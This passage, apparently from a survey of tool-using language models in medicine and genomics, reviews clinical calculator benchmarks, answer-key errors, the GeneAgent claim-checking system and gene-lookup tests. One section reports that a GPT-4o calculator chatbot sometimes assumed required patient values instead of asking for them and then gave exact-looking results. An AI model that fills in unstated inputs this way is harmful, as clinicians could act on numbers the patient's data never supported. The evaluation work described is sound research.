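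A calculator would have prevented some of these errors. In one question on LDL cholesterol, GPT-4 used the right formula and values but calculated 215 − 10 − (385 / 5) as 142 instead of 128. In another question, a scan had shown clots in the arteries of a man's lungs, but GPT-4 wrote that the note did not mention a pulmonary embolism, the medical name for such a clot. A calculator given that input would still have returned the wrong score.

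### Errors in the answer key

Some of the models' answers that were marked wrong were right. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited the reference answers with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web and run code. They had five copies of the model recompute each answer from the note alone and accepted a new answer only if at least four results agreed, or if three agreed and a fourth was close. This produced 887 new answers, of which 220 differed from the original by more than 5%. In another 66 cases, the copies agreed that the value could not be calculated from the note. By this count, at least 27% of the original 1,047 answers were probably wrong.

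In one case, the original pipeline mistook a haemoglobin level of 17.1 g/dL for a level of albumin, a different blood protein, although no living patient has that much albumin. The note gave no albumin level, so the right response was to abstain. Another question asked for a correction that applies to patients with high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low.

Three physicians then recomputed 50 of the disputed answers. Their results matched the new answers in 37 cases and the original ones in ten. Ye and colleagues had picked cases with large disagreements, so these figures do not describe the whole test. They suggest that the new answers are better, although the physicians still disagreed with about a quarter of those they checked.

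The calculators also had bugs. Krohn-Grimberghe compared the code for all 55 with the medical sources and fixed more than 20 errors. In the Charlson Comorbidity Index, which adds up a patient's chronic illnesses, a misspelling of "liver disease" meant that patients with liver disease never got the points for it. In the Child-Pugh score, two digits of the molecular weight of bilirubin were swapped, which made the unit conversion wrong. A model that used such code as a tool would repeat the same errors every time.

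MedCalc-Bench's developers have released several corrected versions since November 2025. *Medmarks* (2026) describes the newer set as having 1,100 questions, 20 for each calculator. Ye and colleagues estimate that version 1.2 replaced about 70% of the original test material. In their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Python scored 62.6% on the original version and 80.5% on version 1.2. The model and its tools were the same, so scores from different versions are weak evidence of which system is better.

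The errors also affect what models learn. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, one on the original answers and one on their corrected answers. On the 887 test questions with new answers, the copy trained on the original answers scored 62.6% and the copy trained on the corrected answers scored 71.4%. They graded both against the new answers, which favours the second copy, but that copy also did better on the 50 questions that the physicians had answered.

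### Scores with code, formulas and calculators

*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score here for a complete system on a corrected version. The system, which uses calculators written by GPT-5.5, answered 86.7% of the questions correctly. The table compares this result with earlier ones. The first row comes from Khandekar and colleagues, the Claude scores come from Ye and colleagues, and Krohn-Grimberghe collected or measured the others. "Verified" is one of the corrected versions.

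| System | Version | Help given | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Original | None | 37.9% |
| GPT-4 | Original | Python | 48.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Original | Python | 62.6% |
| RiskAgent with GPT-4o | Original | Calculators and other tools | 67.7% |
| MedCalc-R1 | Original | Training on similar questions | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2 | Python | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Verified | None | 34.8% |
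| GLM-4.6V | Verified | Formula in the prompt | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.5's calculators with Qwen3-8B | Verified | Calculators | 86.7% |

If about 27% of the original answers are wrong, a system that made no mistakes would score only about 73% against them. MedCalc-R1's score of 74.0% is therefore hard to interpret. Its developers trained it on questions from the same pipeline, so it may have learned to reproduce some of the pipeline's errors.

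Python helps with arithmetic, but the model still has to remember the formula. Krohn-Grimberghe tested how much that matters by adding the calculator's specification to the prompt. GLM-4.6V's score rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. The score of its successor, GLM-4.7, rose from 36.0% to 85.5% on a sample of 275 questions. Both models could run Python in all these tests, although nobody had told them to, and GLM-4.6V may have done so more often. Even so, recalling formulas, which a doctor would look up, was clearly a large part of the test's difficulty.

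GPT-5.2-Thinking, with search and tools, then solved 140 of the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong even when given the formula and some extra guidance. Krohn-Grimberghe combines the two results into an estimate of 94.7%. This assumes that GPT-5.2-Thinking would also have solved every question that GLM-4.6V did, which he did not test. Of the 58 questions that neither model solved, he attributes 19 to faults in the answers or the grading and 29 to probable mistakes by the model. The other ten were ambiguous.

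Ye and colleagues tested four leading models in February 2026, all with web search and code. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the 887 questions when graded against the original answers, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher when graded against the corrected ones. However, Gemini had produced most of the corrections, so a misreading that the models share with Gemini would count as correct.

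Goodell and colleagues directly compared different kinds of tools in *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025). According to a 2026 review, *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, task-specific calculators cut wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based agents and from 88% to 16% for Llama-based agents. They worked better than retrieval or a code interpreter alone. With the same kind of calculators, the Llama agents still made more than three times as many errors as the GPT agents, a difference that arithmetic is unlikely to explain.

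### Having a model write the calculators

Someone has to program each calculator, and medicine has hundreds of them. *AgentMD*, whose first version appeared in 2024, describes a system that uses a language model to do this. Jin, the lead author of GeneGPT, also led this project. The model reads abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and turns the risk scores it finds into Python functions with instructions for interpreting the result. It has produced more than 2,000 calculators, including some that were not available elsewhere on the web. Each comes with its source paper and the size of the study population, so that a user can judge whether to trust it. The model then applies the calculators to descriptions of patients.

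The researchers checked 100 of the calculators by hand. The calculators scored 87.6% for the logic of the calculation and 89.0% for the interpretation of results, and passed 91.6% of their unit tests, which are small checks with known answers. At least one in eight of the sample therefore had some fault in its logic, often because the function would not run. A crash is less dangerous than a wrong risk estimate because the user knows that something has gone wrong.

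AgentMD scored 87.7% on RiskQA, a set of 350 questions about risk calculators, while GPT-4 scored 40.9%. The gap is large enough to show that the calculators helped, but the test is a weaker guide to how AgentMD would perform on real clinical notes. Khandekar, Jin and colleagues point out that earlier tests of calculator tools, including AgentMD's, were either small or automatically constructed.

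Zhong and colleagues check each calculator before using it. Their system searches sites such as MDCalc for the calculator's rules, and a model organises them into a specification that lists the inputs, allowed units, formula and special cases. GPT-5.5 turns the specification into Python. The system runs the code on eight solved examples for that calculator and sends any errors back to GPT-5.5, which has up to four rounds to repair them. The system then uses the same stored code for every patient note.

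Zhong and colleagues trained a separate, much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to read the notes and fill in a form with the values the calculator needs. They put three solved examples in its prompt. The small model never does the calculation. The full system scored 86.7%, compared with 69.5% for the same small model trained to answer the questions directly.

It filled in 97.5% of the values correctly. The calculators need about six values each on average, so even this low error rate makes a fair number of final answers wrong. Most of the remaining failures involved the medical meaning of the note or the benchmark's rules for answers. The eight examples come from the benchmark's training set, so the repairs fit the code to those rules as well as to the medicine. Eight random patients may not trigger a rare branch of a scoring rule, in which case a mistake there would go unnoticed.

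### MeNTi: unit conversion as another tool call

*MeNTi* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses separate tools for unit conversion. Its collection has 44 calculators and 237 unit conversions. It needs so many conversions partly because a laboratory may report a substance by weight or by number of molecules, and the conversion factor depends on the substance. For example, a total cholesterol of 8.3 mmol/L is about 321 mg/dL, but the same factor would be wrong for creatinine.

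In MeNTi, the model first summarises the patient's condition and decides whether the request calls for a calculator or a unit conversion. It then rewrites the request in several ways. A search program compares each version with the tools' names and descriptions and merges the results into a shortlist, from which the model chooses.

Next, the model fills in the calculator's inputs from the patient's history and checks them against the calculator's requirements. If the calculator needs cholesterol in mg/dL and the history gives it in mmol/L, the model writes a new request for a conversion. That request goes through the same search, the conversion tool runs, and its result fills the empty input before the calculator runs. Zhu and colleagues call this nested calling because one tool call takes place inside another.

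For the woman in the first example, MeNTi could convert 132 pounds to 60 kg before calling the Cockcroft-Gault calculator. This works only if the model keeps the word "pounds" when it copies the weight. If it records 132 as kilograms, the units appear to match and nothing triggers a conversion. The conversion tools also don't help with medical judgement. Zhu and colleagues mention that a model may confuse rheumatic heart disease with congestive heart failure, which would put a wrong answer in a slot that has no units.

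The researchers tested MeNTi on CalcQA, a benchmark they built from 100 real cases. Physicians chose a calculator for each case, explained why, and recorded the result. A language model then turned these records into user requests that do not name the calculator, so the agent has to choose it. The researchers measure calculator choice, slot filling and unit conversion separately, as well as the final result, to show where an answer went wrong. They report that MeNTi clearly improved on the other methods, but with only 100 cases, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

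### Missing information: the Michigan chatbot

In MedCalc-Bench, the model gets the whole note at once. A doctor talking to a chatbot may leave something out, and the chatbot then has to ask for it. Kumar, Seifi and colleagues (2025) built such a chatbot at the University of Michigan and described it in *An LLM-Powered Clinical Calculator Chatbot Backed by Verifiable Clinical Calculators*. It connects GPT-4o to 11 calculators that cover the ten most popular pages on MDCalc. The researchers programmed these calculators from published formulas.

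For each message, the chatbot retrieves a description of the most relevant calculator and gives it to GPT-4o along with the conversation and the list of tools. If values are missing, GPT-4o is supposed to ask for them. Once it has them, it writes a tool call, and OpenAI's software ensures that every required input is present and has the right type. The calculator then runs on the researchers' computer. Asterisks in the reply mark the calculator's output so the user can tell it from the model's own text.

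Kumar and colleagues wrote simulated conversations and ran each one five times. Two of the conversations were about calculations. Each had 50 messages, many of which were deliberately missing a value. One used full sentences and the other used medical shorthand, such as "pt" for patient and "HTN" for hypertension.

| | GPT-4o alone | With calculators |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, full sentences | 61.8% | 86.4% |
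| Wrong calculation results, full sentences | 16.8% | 0% |
| Correct responses, shorthand | 62.0% | 79.2% |
| Wrong calculation results, shorthand | 18.0% | 2.4% |

The calculators eliminated wrong results in the full-sentence conversation, but 13.6% of the chatbot's responses were still incorrect. In 4.0% of responses, it did not offer the user the option of supplying an optional value, and in 3.6% it asked for an optional value as if it were required. In 2.0% it stopped asking before it had everything it needed, and in another 2.0% it did not check which of several suitable calculators the user wanted.

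The last 2.0% is more worrying, because the chatbot assumed a required value instead of asking for it. The software can check that a required weight is present and is a number, but it cannot tell whether the user provided it. The calculator then produces an exact result that may be wrong for the actual patient. Kumar and colleagues list these assumptions separately from wrong calculation results, so the 0% for wrong results does not mean that every number was safe to use. GPT-4o alone assumed values in 2.4% of messages, so the calculators made almost no difference to this kind of hallucination.

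All the wrong results in the shorthand conversation came from one calculator, the Wells criteria for pulmonary embolism. The arithmetic was right, but GPT-4o had misread the shorthand and entered the wrong values. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the chatbot is not ready for clinical use. They also doubt that the design would extend easily to the more than 200 calculators on MDCalc, since OpenAI recommends giving a model no more than 20 tools.

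### Choosing the right calculator

A doctor may ask how severe a patient's pneumonia is without saying which score to use, so the model has to choose one. Wan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*, tested this choice without requiring any calculation. They took published case reports in which the doctors had used one of 35 calculators and cut each report off just before the calculator appeared. For each of 1,009 questions, the model had to pick the missing calculator from four options or choose "None of the above", which was correct a fifth of the time.

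OpenAI's o1, the best of nine models, answered 75.4% of the questions correctly. On a subset of 100 questions, the researchers compared it with a medical student and a first-year resident, who worked without reference material. The trainees averaged 79.5% and o1 scored 66.0%. One trainee scored 90% and the other 69%, and only the higher scorer did significantly better than o1. Two trainees are too few to show how doctors in general would compare, and o1 is now an old model.

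Among the best models, 49.3% of errors were comprehension errors, and only 7.1% came from incorrect knowledge of a calculator. For example, GPT-4o might treat a new SOFA score, which measures organ failure, as unnecessary because the patient already had one. But doctors may repeat the score as a patient's condition changes.

Some of the other "errors" were reasonable alternatives, because only the calculator that the doctors in the report had used counted as correct, and another might have worked just as well. Wan and colleagues reduced this problem by never offering two similar calculators together, such as the two common scores for pneumonia. This makes the grading fairer but removes some of the hardest choices a doctor faces.

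Later tests require the agent to choose a calculator and carry out the rest of the calculation. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) gives the agent a patient database, Google Search and Python through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The agent has to find the patient's data and the calculator's rules, and the test grades its choice of calculator, its evidence and its final number separately.

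*MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 2,268 cases with 77 calculators. About half the cases need more than one calculator, and in those the request describes a medical goal without naming the calculators. For instance, a doctor deciding on blood thinners may ask about the risks of both stroke and bleeding, which takes two scores. In 62 cases, one calculator needs the result of another. In a similar example from Kumar and colleagues, the ATRIA score for bleeding risk takes kidney function as an input, so the agent has to estimate that first.

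MedRaC, a 2025 system that retrieves a formula and writes code to apply it, did poorly on these requests. It had been the strongest competitor when the request named the calculator, but without the name it often could not find the formula, and it scored zero on all 62 linked cases.

Zhao and colleagues' own agent checks the inputs before it runs a calculator. It looks for missing values, wrong types, options the calculator does not allow, and wrong units, and then compares the values with the patient's record. If it finds a problem, it extracts the values again. The unit check should catch a weight recorded as 132 pounds. If the model records 132 pounds as 132 kg, only the comparison with the record can reveal the mistake, and a language model has to make that comparison.

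The agent did better than the other methods on all three kinds of case. When a case needed several calculators, it beat ReAct, the next best method, by 22 percentage points in the share of scores it got right and by 19 points in the share of values it extracted correctly. On the linked cases, its lead over MeNTi fell from 32 points on the first calculators in the chain to 15 on the final ones, partly because errors in the earlier results carried over.

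## GeneAgent, 2024 to 2025: checking a drafted answer against databases

GeneGPT and the clinical calculators get a fact or a number from a tool before they answer. GeneAgent reverses this order. A model first drafts a complete answer from memory, and tools then check the draft's claims. This suits questions that call for interpretation, because there may be no single record to look up. Wang, Jin and colleagues at NCBI described the system in a 2024 preprint, *GeneAgent*, and published the final version in *Nature Methods* in 2025.

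### Naming what a group of genes does

Many experiments produce a list of genes. For example, a researcher may compare tumours that respond to a drug with tumours that don't, and find 20 genes that are more active in one group. Researchers use gene-set analysis to look for what these genes have in common, such as a role in copying DNA or fighting infection.

The traditional method is enrichment analysis, which compares the list with groups of genes that curators have already named. Suppose a database covers N genes, a pathway in it has K genes, and the researcher's list has n. If the list were random, the probability of finding at least k of the pathway's genes on it would be:

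P = Σ (i = k to n) C(K, i) × C(N − K, n − i) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 12,120 genes in the database, 100 in the pathway and 20 on the list, the probability of three or more shared genes is about 1 in 1,800. The software would therefore report the pathway as a likely match.

This method can only return names that are already in a database, and the databases are incomplete. A language model can propose a new name and explain it. In *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on gene groups from Gene Ontology (GO), a standard catalogue of what genes do. GPT-4 proposed a name similar to the curators' in 73% of cases.

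Wrong names are hard to spot because they usually refer to something real. In *PathGround*, Ye (2026) asked GPT-4.1 which pathways 229 gene sets belonged to. The model named a pathway that exists in KEGG or Reactome, two large pathway databases, in 96.7% of its claims, but the genes supported only 70.8% of the claims. One set had 15 genes from the TCA cycle, which cells use to extract energy, and a few immune genes. GPT-4.1 suggested "Interferon Signaling", a real pathway that shared only two genes with the set.

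Cautious wording also did little to distinguish unsupported explanations from supported ones, since GPT-4.1 phrased 93.8% of the unsupported explanations cautiously and 91.2% of the supported ones. The support rate depends on Ye's rule that at least three genes must match. It rises to 84.6% if two are enough and falls to 49.9% if five are needed, but many real pathway names lacked support under every rule Ye tried.

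### How GeneAgent checks a draft

GeneAgent uses the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and works in seven steps:

1. GPT-4 receives the gene symbols and drafts a name for their shared process, followed by several paragraphs on what the genes do.
2. It turns the name into claims that can be checked, such as that the genes are involved in a certain process.
3. A component called selfVeri-Agent takes the gene symbols from each claim, chooses an API, and retrieves the genes' known functions.
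4. It compares the claim with this evidence and marks it supported, partially supported or refuted. The verdicts and the evidence go into a verification report.
5. GPT-4 uses the report to keep or change the name. If it changes the name, it also revises the paragraphs.
6. selfVeri-Agent checks claims from the paragraphs, which are mostly about individual genes, and checks the name a second time.
7. GPT-4 writes the final name and explanation from the second report.

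GeneAgent gets its evidence from 18 databases through four APIs. Two of these, g:Profiler and Enrichr, run enrichment analysis on the whole group of genes and return the five best matches. GeneAgent mostly uses them to check names. For single genes, it relies more on E-utilities, which provides gene records and PubMed papers, and on a custom API for data on diseases, protein interactions and related topics.

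The preprint traces a few gene sets through this cycle. One comes from NeST, a map of groups of proteins that work together in cancer, and contains AKT1, CTNNB1, EGF, EGFR, NF2 and PTEN. Its reference name is negative regulation of EGFR, a receptor that triggers cell growth. GPT-4's draft name, "EGFR Signaling Pathway Regulation", was close.

selfVeri-Agent then checked the claim that these six genes regulate the EGFR pathway. The enrichment results included endometrial cancer, prostate cancer, breast cancer and a stem-cell pathway. It reported that the data did not directly support the claim, and GeneAgent dropped the name. The final answer was "Cell Proliferation and Adhesion Regulation", which is vaguer and further from the reference. The evidence had not contradicted the draft, however. Faulty EGFR signalling contributes to several cancers, and the databases had simply filed the same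 genes under the names of the diseases.

Wang and colleagues present this case as a failure. GeneAgent did better on another NeST group, whose reference name is "Protein nuclear transport". GPT-4 alone called it "Telomere maintenance and nuclear transport", while GeneAgent's final name was "Nucleocytoplasmic transport", with no mention of telomeres, the ends of chromosomes.

### The test on 1,106 gene sets

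Wang and colleagues tested GeneAgent on 1,000 gene sets from GO, 50 from NeST and 56 from MSigDB, another collection of named gene sets. The sets had between three and 456 genes. For comparison, they ran the same GPT-4 with the same drafting prompt but without the checks. This test isolates the effect of verification much better than the comparison between GeneGPT and the new Bing isolated the effect of tools.

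The GeneAgent study scored each generated name against a reference name in two ways. ROUGE counts the words or word sequences that the two names share. The second score measures semantic similarity. A program called MedCPT converts each name into a vector (a list of numbers), and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Names with similar meanings should score high, up to a maximum of 1, even if they use different words.

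| Measure | GPT-4 alone | GeneAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity, GO | 0.689 | 0.705 |
| Mean similarity, NeST | 0.708 | 0.761 |
| Mean similarity, MSigDB | 0.722 | 0.736 |
| Names with similarity above 0.7 | 545 | 614 |
| Names with similarity above 0.9 | 104 | 170 |
| Names with similarity of 1 | 3 | 15 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared word sequence), MSigDB | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| ROUGE-2 (shared word pairs), MSigDB | 0.074 | 0.155 |

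The average similarity gain across all the sets is only about 0.02, although it is statistically significant. The improvement is clearer in the number of near-perfect names, which rose from 104 to 170. Even after checking, 492 of the 1,106 names (44%) scored 0.7 or less.

The similarity score measures how close a suggested name is to the reference name, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that the name is 70% correct. For a gene set about how heart muscle grows under stress, GPT-4 suggested "calcium signaling pathway regulation", which scored 0.500, higher than 60% of 12,320 candidate terms. Names that scored between 0.7 and 0.9 were often too broad. In the GO sets, 75% of them were closer to a more general term in the catalogue than to the reference.

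On MSigDB, ROUGE-L rose by 0.071 but semantic similarity by only 0.014, so some of the improvement may come from adopting the databases' wording rather than from a better understanding of the genes. *BRAINCELL-AID* (2025) also suggests that wording matters for these scores. It trained a Llama model on GO terms written out as text, and the model's score for shared single words was 14% above GeneAgent's and 20% above GPT-4's.

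### What the 92% figure measures

GeneAgent produced 15,903 claims for the 1,106 sets and checked all but 0.4% of them. It marked 84% of the checked claims as supported, 1% as partially supported and 8% as refuted. For the other 7%, selfVeri-Agent wrote a report but gave no clear verdict. At least one claim lacked full support in 794 of the gene sets, and GeneAgent revised its answer for 703 of those.

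NIH (2025) states in its announcement of the system that 92% of GeneAgent's self-checks were correct. Two experts reviewed its verdicts on 132 claims from ten randomly chosen NeST sets and judged 122 of them correct. If the claims were independent, the margin of error would run from about 87% to 96%, but claims about the same genes are likely to be right or wrong together. The sample also contained no GO sets, which made up most of the test. Both experts were co-authors of the preprint, according to its list of contributions.

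The 92% figure is good evidence that GPT-4 could read the database results, but weaker evidence of how often verification led to the right answer. The experts judged whether each verdict matched the evidence GeneAgent had retrieved, and their instructions did not ask them to check independently whether the claim was true. By that standard, the verdict on the EGFR name could count as correct, because the retrieved pathway names did not mention EGFR.

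*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) describes a stricter test for claim-checking agents. Part of it consists of 101 claims about how one protein affects another, built from the curated database SIGNOR. The researchers created some false claims by reversing the effect, for example from activation to inhibition. Human experts, who also searched the literature, judged 38 claims supported and 63 refuted, so an agent that accepts anything plausible would do badly.

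### Overlap with the answer key

The reference names in GeneAgent's test come largely from the same kinds of databases it uses for checking. If GeneAgent could look up a GO set in GO, the test would measure little more than whether it could copy the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore turned off g:Profiler, which searches GO, when they tested the GO sets, and MSigDB's own collection in Enrichr when they tested the MSigDB sets. They describe no such restriction for NeST.

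These measures block direct lookup, but related databases can still contain strong hints. For the MSigDB set "Peroxisome", named after a small compartment in cells, g:Profiler's best match is "protein localization to peroxisome", and GeneAgent could still use g:Profiler in that test. GeneAgent's names were closer to the references than g:Profiler's top results were, so it did more than copy such matches. But in the comparison with GPT-4 alone, only GeneAgent had access to related answers.

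The overlap is more serious in two smaller tests. In one, GPT-4 listed several functions for each MSigDB set, with GeneAgent's verification report in its prompt. Of the terms it listed, 80.7% exactly matched a significant result from g:Profiler, compared with 56.0% when it had no description of the genes. Wang and colleagues interpret the higher match rate as a sign of fewer hallucinations, but the verification reports could already contain g:Profiler results, so the prompts may have included some of the correct answers.

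The other test used seven gene sets from mouse melanoma cells. Two experts, who didn't know which system had written each answer, found GeneAgent's more relevant and comprehensive overall. GeneAgent also exactly matched two reference names, "Rap1 signaling pathway" and "Bacterial invasion of epithelial cells". But the reference names came from an enrichment analysis with KEGG, which GeneAgent can search through both g:Profiler and Enrichr. "Bacterial invasion" is also an odd description of melanoma cells, and may not tell a cancer researcher what the genes are doing there.

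Overlap helps in everyday use, because a researcher wants the tool to find a known pathway if there is one. The test is less informative about how GeneAgent handles genes whose shared function is not yet in any database, even though such genes are one of the main reasons to use a language model for this task.

### When a true claim is missing from the databases

A database may lack a true claim because curators have not added it yet. *Affinage* (2026), which describes a system that annotates genes from published papers, notes that curated databases often lag behind the literature and that a large share of human proteins have little or no description. A checker that treats missing evidence as counterevidence will therefore remove some correct statements, especially those about the newest findings.

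This can happen even with well-known facts. GPT-4 drafted a name about prostate cancer progression for a set of genes that respond to male hormones. selfVeri-Agent first supported the name, then reported that it could not fully verify that KLK2 and KLK3 are well-known markers of prostate cancer, although KLK3 encodes PSA, the protein measured in the standard blood test. GeneAgent changed the name to "Cytoplasmic Protein Interaction and Regulation", and the name's similarity to the reference fell from 0.615 to 0.384.

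One remedy is a separate verdict for missing evidence. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026), a framework for evaluating scientific agents, instructs its biomedical judge to mark a claim "unverifiable" when the evidence does not address it and "refuted" only when the evidence contradicts it. With that rule, GeneAgent could have kept the EGFR name and told the user it had found no direct confirmation.

GeneAgent can also accept a wrong name. It labelled the genes DDC, TH and SCN2B "Catecholamine Biosynthesis", but the reference name was "response to pyrethroid" (pyrethroids are a type of insecticide). The evidence linked DDC and TH, but not SCN2B, to related processes. selfVeri-Agent identified this gap but still marked the claim "supported", although "partially supported" would have been more accurate.

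Checking a draft also does little about omissions, because an answer can be incomplete even if every claim in it passes verification. For one of the mouse sets, GeneAgent answered "Cytosolic ribosome", which covered 13 of 49 genes and left out the genes for mitochondrial ribosomes.

### Asking a model to check itself

GeneAgent checks GPT-4's draft against outside evidence. This takes more resources than asking GPT-4 to reread the draft without databases, but it avoids part of the circularity of using the same memory to produce and judge an answer. If GPT-4 wrongly associates a gene with a pathway, it may make the same mistake when rereading and become more confident.

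Research on self-correction generally supports this design. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) cites studies in which checking without outside feedback produced limited or unstable gains. Some of the reported gains depended on feedback based on the correct answer. Wang and colleagues also found that GeneAgent did better than GPT-4 using step-by-step reasoning, and that their chosen verification strategy did better than the others they tested.

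GeneAgent's check is not fully independent, because GPT-4 both writes the draft and interprets the evidence. In tests of a business agent, *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) found signs that a model judges its own work less well than a separate checker does, even when both have outside information. GeneAgent could use a different model or a fixed rule to give the verdicts. PathGround's rule, for instance, counts the genes that the list shares with the named pathway and needs no language model.

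Verifying an answer also takes many more steps than generating one. GeneAgent called databases 19,273 times to check 15,848 claims, which is about 14 claims and 17 calls per gene set. GPT-4 alone needs one request and no database calls. GeneAgent also has to generate the claims, interpret the evidence for each one, and revise the answer. Checking would take even more steps if every claim needed a literature search. *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* (2026) describes an agent that may search PubMed up to five times per claim, so 14 claims could take 70 searches. That many searches may be acceptable for a researcher about to spend months on an experiment, but it is a lot for a simple question.

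### Later systems

Several later systems also check claims after drafting. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (2026) describes a similar loop that splits an answer into single facts, retrieves new text for each one, and rewrites those it finds false, for up to three rounds. *ViroBioTree* (2026), which describes the functions of viral proteins, uses a rule-based checker to flag unsupported claims before writing its report.

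*Knowledge-guided contextual gene set analysis with large language models* (Wang, Day and colleagues, 2026) describes cGSA, a later method from some of GeneAgent's developers. It uses databases before the model drafts an answer, whereas GeneAgent checks the draft afterwards. cGSA groups interacting genes into clusters and runs enrichment analysis on each. GPT-4o then selects the pathways that fit the experiment and summarises them. Since the model starts from a list of real, statistically supported pathways, it has less opportunity to invent one. *Automated Enrichment Analysis with GraphRAG* (2026) describes a similar approach that retrieves enrichment results before the model writes its interpretation.

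The researchers tested cGSA on 102 gene sets from published studies. They counted two names as a match if their similarity was at least 0.5, and combined the share of cGSA's pathways that were correct with the share of reference pathways it found. The combined score was 0.879, which was 37% better than GPT-4o alone but only 5% better than Enrichr. Two experts who reviewed the same results by hand gave a score of 0.850. cGSA returned an average of 15 pathways per set, compared with 107 from Enrichr, which left much less to read. cGSA was also the only system that received a description of the experiment, and the comparison did not include GeneAgent, so it is unclear whether looking up pathways first works better than checking a draft afterwards.

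PathGround offers a way to compare them because it can audit any system's answers from outside. Ye proposes using it on systems like GeneAgent to see whether database access increases the share of pathways that the genes support, or only the share of pathway names that exist. So far, Ye has fully tested only GPT-4.1, without tools.

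## Web and literature search compared with database calls

GeneGPT and GeneAgent depend on connections to particular databases, and someone has to build and maintain each one. Web search takes less work, and many chatbots already include it. In the 2023 tests, Microsoft's search-based Bing did about as well as GeneGPT on questions about gene names and diseases, but it got almost no questions about SNPs and DNA sequences right. Later studies found much the same pattern.

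### The 2025 GeneTuring study

Shang and colleagues tested GPT-4o with and without web access on an enlarged GeneTuring set of 16 tasks with 100 questions each. Of the four new tasks, one is to translate a gene's DNA into the amino acids of its protein, one is to give the DNA at a particular position in the genome, and two are to write code for aligning DNA.

The researchers compared ten settings. Six were models without added tools: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini Advanced, BioGPT and BioMedLM. The others were GPT-4o with web access, GeneGPT with its full and slim prompts, and SeqSnap, the researchers' own system, which connects GPT-4o to NCBI's APIs. They collected three answers per question from each setting and graded all 48,000 by hand on four measures:

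- **Comprehension** is the share of questions that the model understood.
- **Hallucination** is the share of understood questions on which the answer scored zero.
- **Abstention**, which they call "incapacity awareness", is the share of understood questions on which the model said it could not answer.
- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that earned full or partial credit.

They also calculated an overall score that penalises hallucination. An entirely wrong answer gets −1, while an abstention or a misunderstood question gets 0. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question therefore averages zero instead of 0.5, and a random pick among 24 chromosomes averages about −0.92. Kalai and colleagues propose the same penalty for a confidence threshold of 50%, except that the penalty isn't stated in the GeneTuring questions. Some false statements still go unpenalised because the disease questions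 are again scored by recall, which ignores wrong genes in the answer.

Web access made the biggest difference in converting Ensembl codes to gene symbols, where GPT-4o went from being wrong 99% of the time to being right 99% of the time. Errors also fell sharply on questions about gene aliases and which chromosome a gene is on. On both tasks, GPT-4o with web access did better than any other setting, including SeqSnap and GeneGPT. One possible reason ordinary search did better than specialised calls on these questions is that a search engine can find pages from many databases, not only NCBI's.

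Web access barely changed GPT-4o's results on the two SNP tasks, probably because few web pages cover rare variants, which had also limited Bing.

The researchers used OpenAI's API for GPT-4o without web access and the ChatGPT website for GPT-4o with it, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of search. The two setups may have differed in other ways, such as hidden instructions, but such differences are unlikely to explain why GPT-4o went from almost always wrong to almost always right on Ensembl codes.

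The models abstained most often when asked to align DNA. When asked which species a sequence came from, Gemini Advanced replied that a short sequence was not enough to tell. When converting gene names, models without tools rarely abstained and often hallucinated.

### How SeqSnap routes a question

SeqSnap starts by having GPT-4o sort the user's question into a category. The category determines which NCBI service the program calls:

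- For a DNA sequence to align, it sends the sequence to BLAST and checks until the result is ready.
- For a question about an SNP, it requests the record's summary with esummary.
- For a position in the genome, it fetches the DNA with efetch.

GPT-4o then turns the reply into a readable answer. If a user asks for the DNA at chr8:7081648–7081782, for example, efetch supplies the 135 letters, so GPT-4o doesn't have to generate them from its training. In GeneGPT, the model writes each web address itself. SeqSnap's fixed routes leave less room for error, but its developers have to add a route for each new kind of request.

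SeqSnap had the highest overall score of the ten settings. It answered every question correctly on both SNP tasks and on DNA extraction, matched 92% of human DNA sequences to the right chromosome, and scored 85% on identifying the species. GeneGPT, with its full prompt and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 91% and 84% on the last two tasks. The newer model made little difference on these tasks because BLAST did the difficult work of matching the sequences. The human DNA questions required only the chromosome, so these scores are not comparable with the 0.44 that GeneGPT got when it also had to give the exact position.

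The model and prompt mattered more on DNA extraction, a task with no example in GeneGPT's prompt. GeneGPT scored 35% with the full prompt and 70% with the slim one. GeneGPT scored zero on amino acid translation, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o with web access did best. Translation follows a fixed table that pairs each group of three DNA letters with an amino acid or a stop signal, so a model can do it without looking anything up.

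SeqSnap's scores probably overstate its performance somewhat. The same team built it, wrote the questions and graded the answers, and its routes closely match several of the tasks. The extraction questions also begin with an instruction to use the NCBI database.

The study also used versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from May and June 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models have memorized. The distinction between search and database calls has become less clear. E-utilities works through ordinary web addresses, so an agent that can open any address could fetch an SNP record directly from NCBI.

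### Answering from articles: BioASQ

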